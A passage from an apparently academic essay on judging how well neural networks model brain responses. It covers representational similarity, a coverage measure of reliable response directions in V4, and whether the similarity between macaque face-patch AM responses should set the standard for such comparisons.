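| Network A | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Network B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.11 |

Both networks predict V1 equally well, but B also predicts everything else well, so its fit to V1 gives little reason to think it resembles V1 in particular. In the real data, the patterns were very consistent from person to person, and no network reproduced them as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA networks, which learn from video and had the highest scores overall, failed this test for most regions. Höfling and colleagues based these results mainly on RSA because linear predictivity had reached its ceiling.

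The patterns were compared with a map of the brain's wiring from 1,065 people. Areas tended to be better at predicting the regions they were strongly connected to, but this relation was clearly above chance in only six regions, which did not include the face complex.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, examined a single region instead. A prediction score doesn't show which aspects of the response a network predicts correctly. The researchers used scans of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times. They predicted one half of each person's repeated scans from the other half to find the directions of response that reliably recur. Three directions carried 88.6% of the total weight on average.

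They then predicted the same responses from another person's brain or from a network, and measured how much of each reliable direction lay within the space of predicted responses. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length one that span the predictions, and *u* is a reliable direction, the coverage is

$$\lVert Q^{\top}u \rVert^2$$

This measure is 1 if the predictions can vary fully along *u* and 0 if they never vary along it. Another person's brain covered 96% of the leading direction and a weighted average of 87% of the first ten directions.

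Nakamura and colleagues compared four networks trained on photographs with untrained copies. In 29 cases, a trained network and its untrained copy predicted a region almost equally accurately, with an average difference of 0.0024. Yet the trained networks covered more of the reliable directions, by 0.149 on average. In 23 of the 29 cases, the gap in coverage was larger than 90% of the gaps between pairs of human brains that predicted about equally well, and in 21 of those 23 the trained network covered more.

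An untrained network can match a trained one on accuracy while missing reliable parts of the brain's response. Coverage measures whether the predictions vary along a direction, but not whether they are correct along it. Nakamura and colleagues call high coverage conditional evidence, meaning that it applies only to one region, one set of pictures and one kind of decoder.

### What the yardstick can do for faces

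The study by Nakamura and colleagues stops at V4, well before the face regions, and none of these comparisons used recordings from macaque face patches. Nobody has yet measured which transformations map one monkey's AM onto another's, so the standard is still only a proposal for faces.

Using the match between monkeys as the standard would improve on how most researchers now compare networks with brains. Dong and colleagues called their match coarse-grained but had no principled way to decide how coarse a match may be. If one monkey's AM predicts another's only when its cells' responses can be freely combined, we shouldn't reject a network for lacking the axes of individual AM cells. If cells in different monkeys share axes, a network that has only the right combinations falls short, and the match Higgins and colleagues found between single units and neurons becomes much more important. Measuring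 coverage would also be useful, because a network could score well by predicting pose and lighting while missing the smaller differences between people.

The standard is less helpful when individuals differ in ways that matter. Thobani and colleagues note that even the number of functional areas varies between people, citing research on face-selective regions. In monkeys, AM cells change their axes for familiar faces, so those faces should evoke different responses in two animals that know different individuals. If the experimenter makes the maps flexible enough to compensate for such differences, they may also hide real differences between a monkey and a network.

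Brains can also respond alike for reasons unrelated to recognising faces. Two macaques inherit the same kind of retina, the same cell types and much the same wiring, and they grow up seeing similar things. A network that computed face coordinates by the same steps as AM, but from an evenly sampled picture and without those cell types, might therefore predict a monkey's responses less well than a second monkey would. It would then fail the test even if none of the missing details mattered to the computation. The patterns that Höfling and colleagues measured may partly arise this way, since in some regions they follow the brain's wiring.

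Comparing macaques with people instead of with one another would remove some of these shared details, but not those that all primates inherit. It would also broaden the claim from one species to two. If monkeys recognise individuals differently from people, as Rossion and Taubert suspect, the comparison could remove part of the mechanism along with the shared details. The similarity between brains is therefore a reasonable upper limit on how closely a model should have to match a brain, but a model that falls short of it may still share the mechanism.
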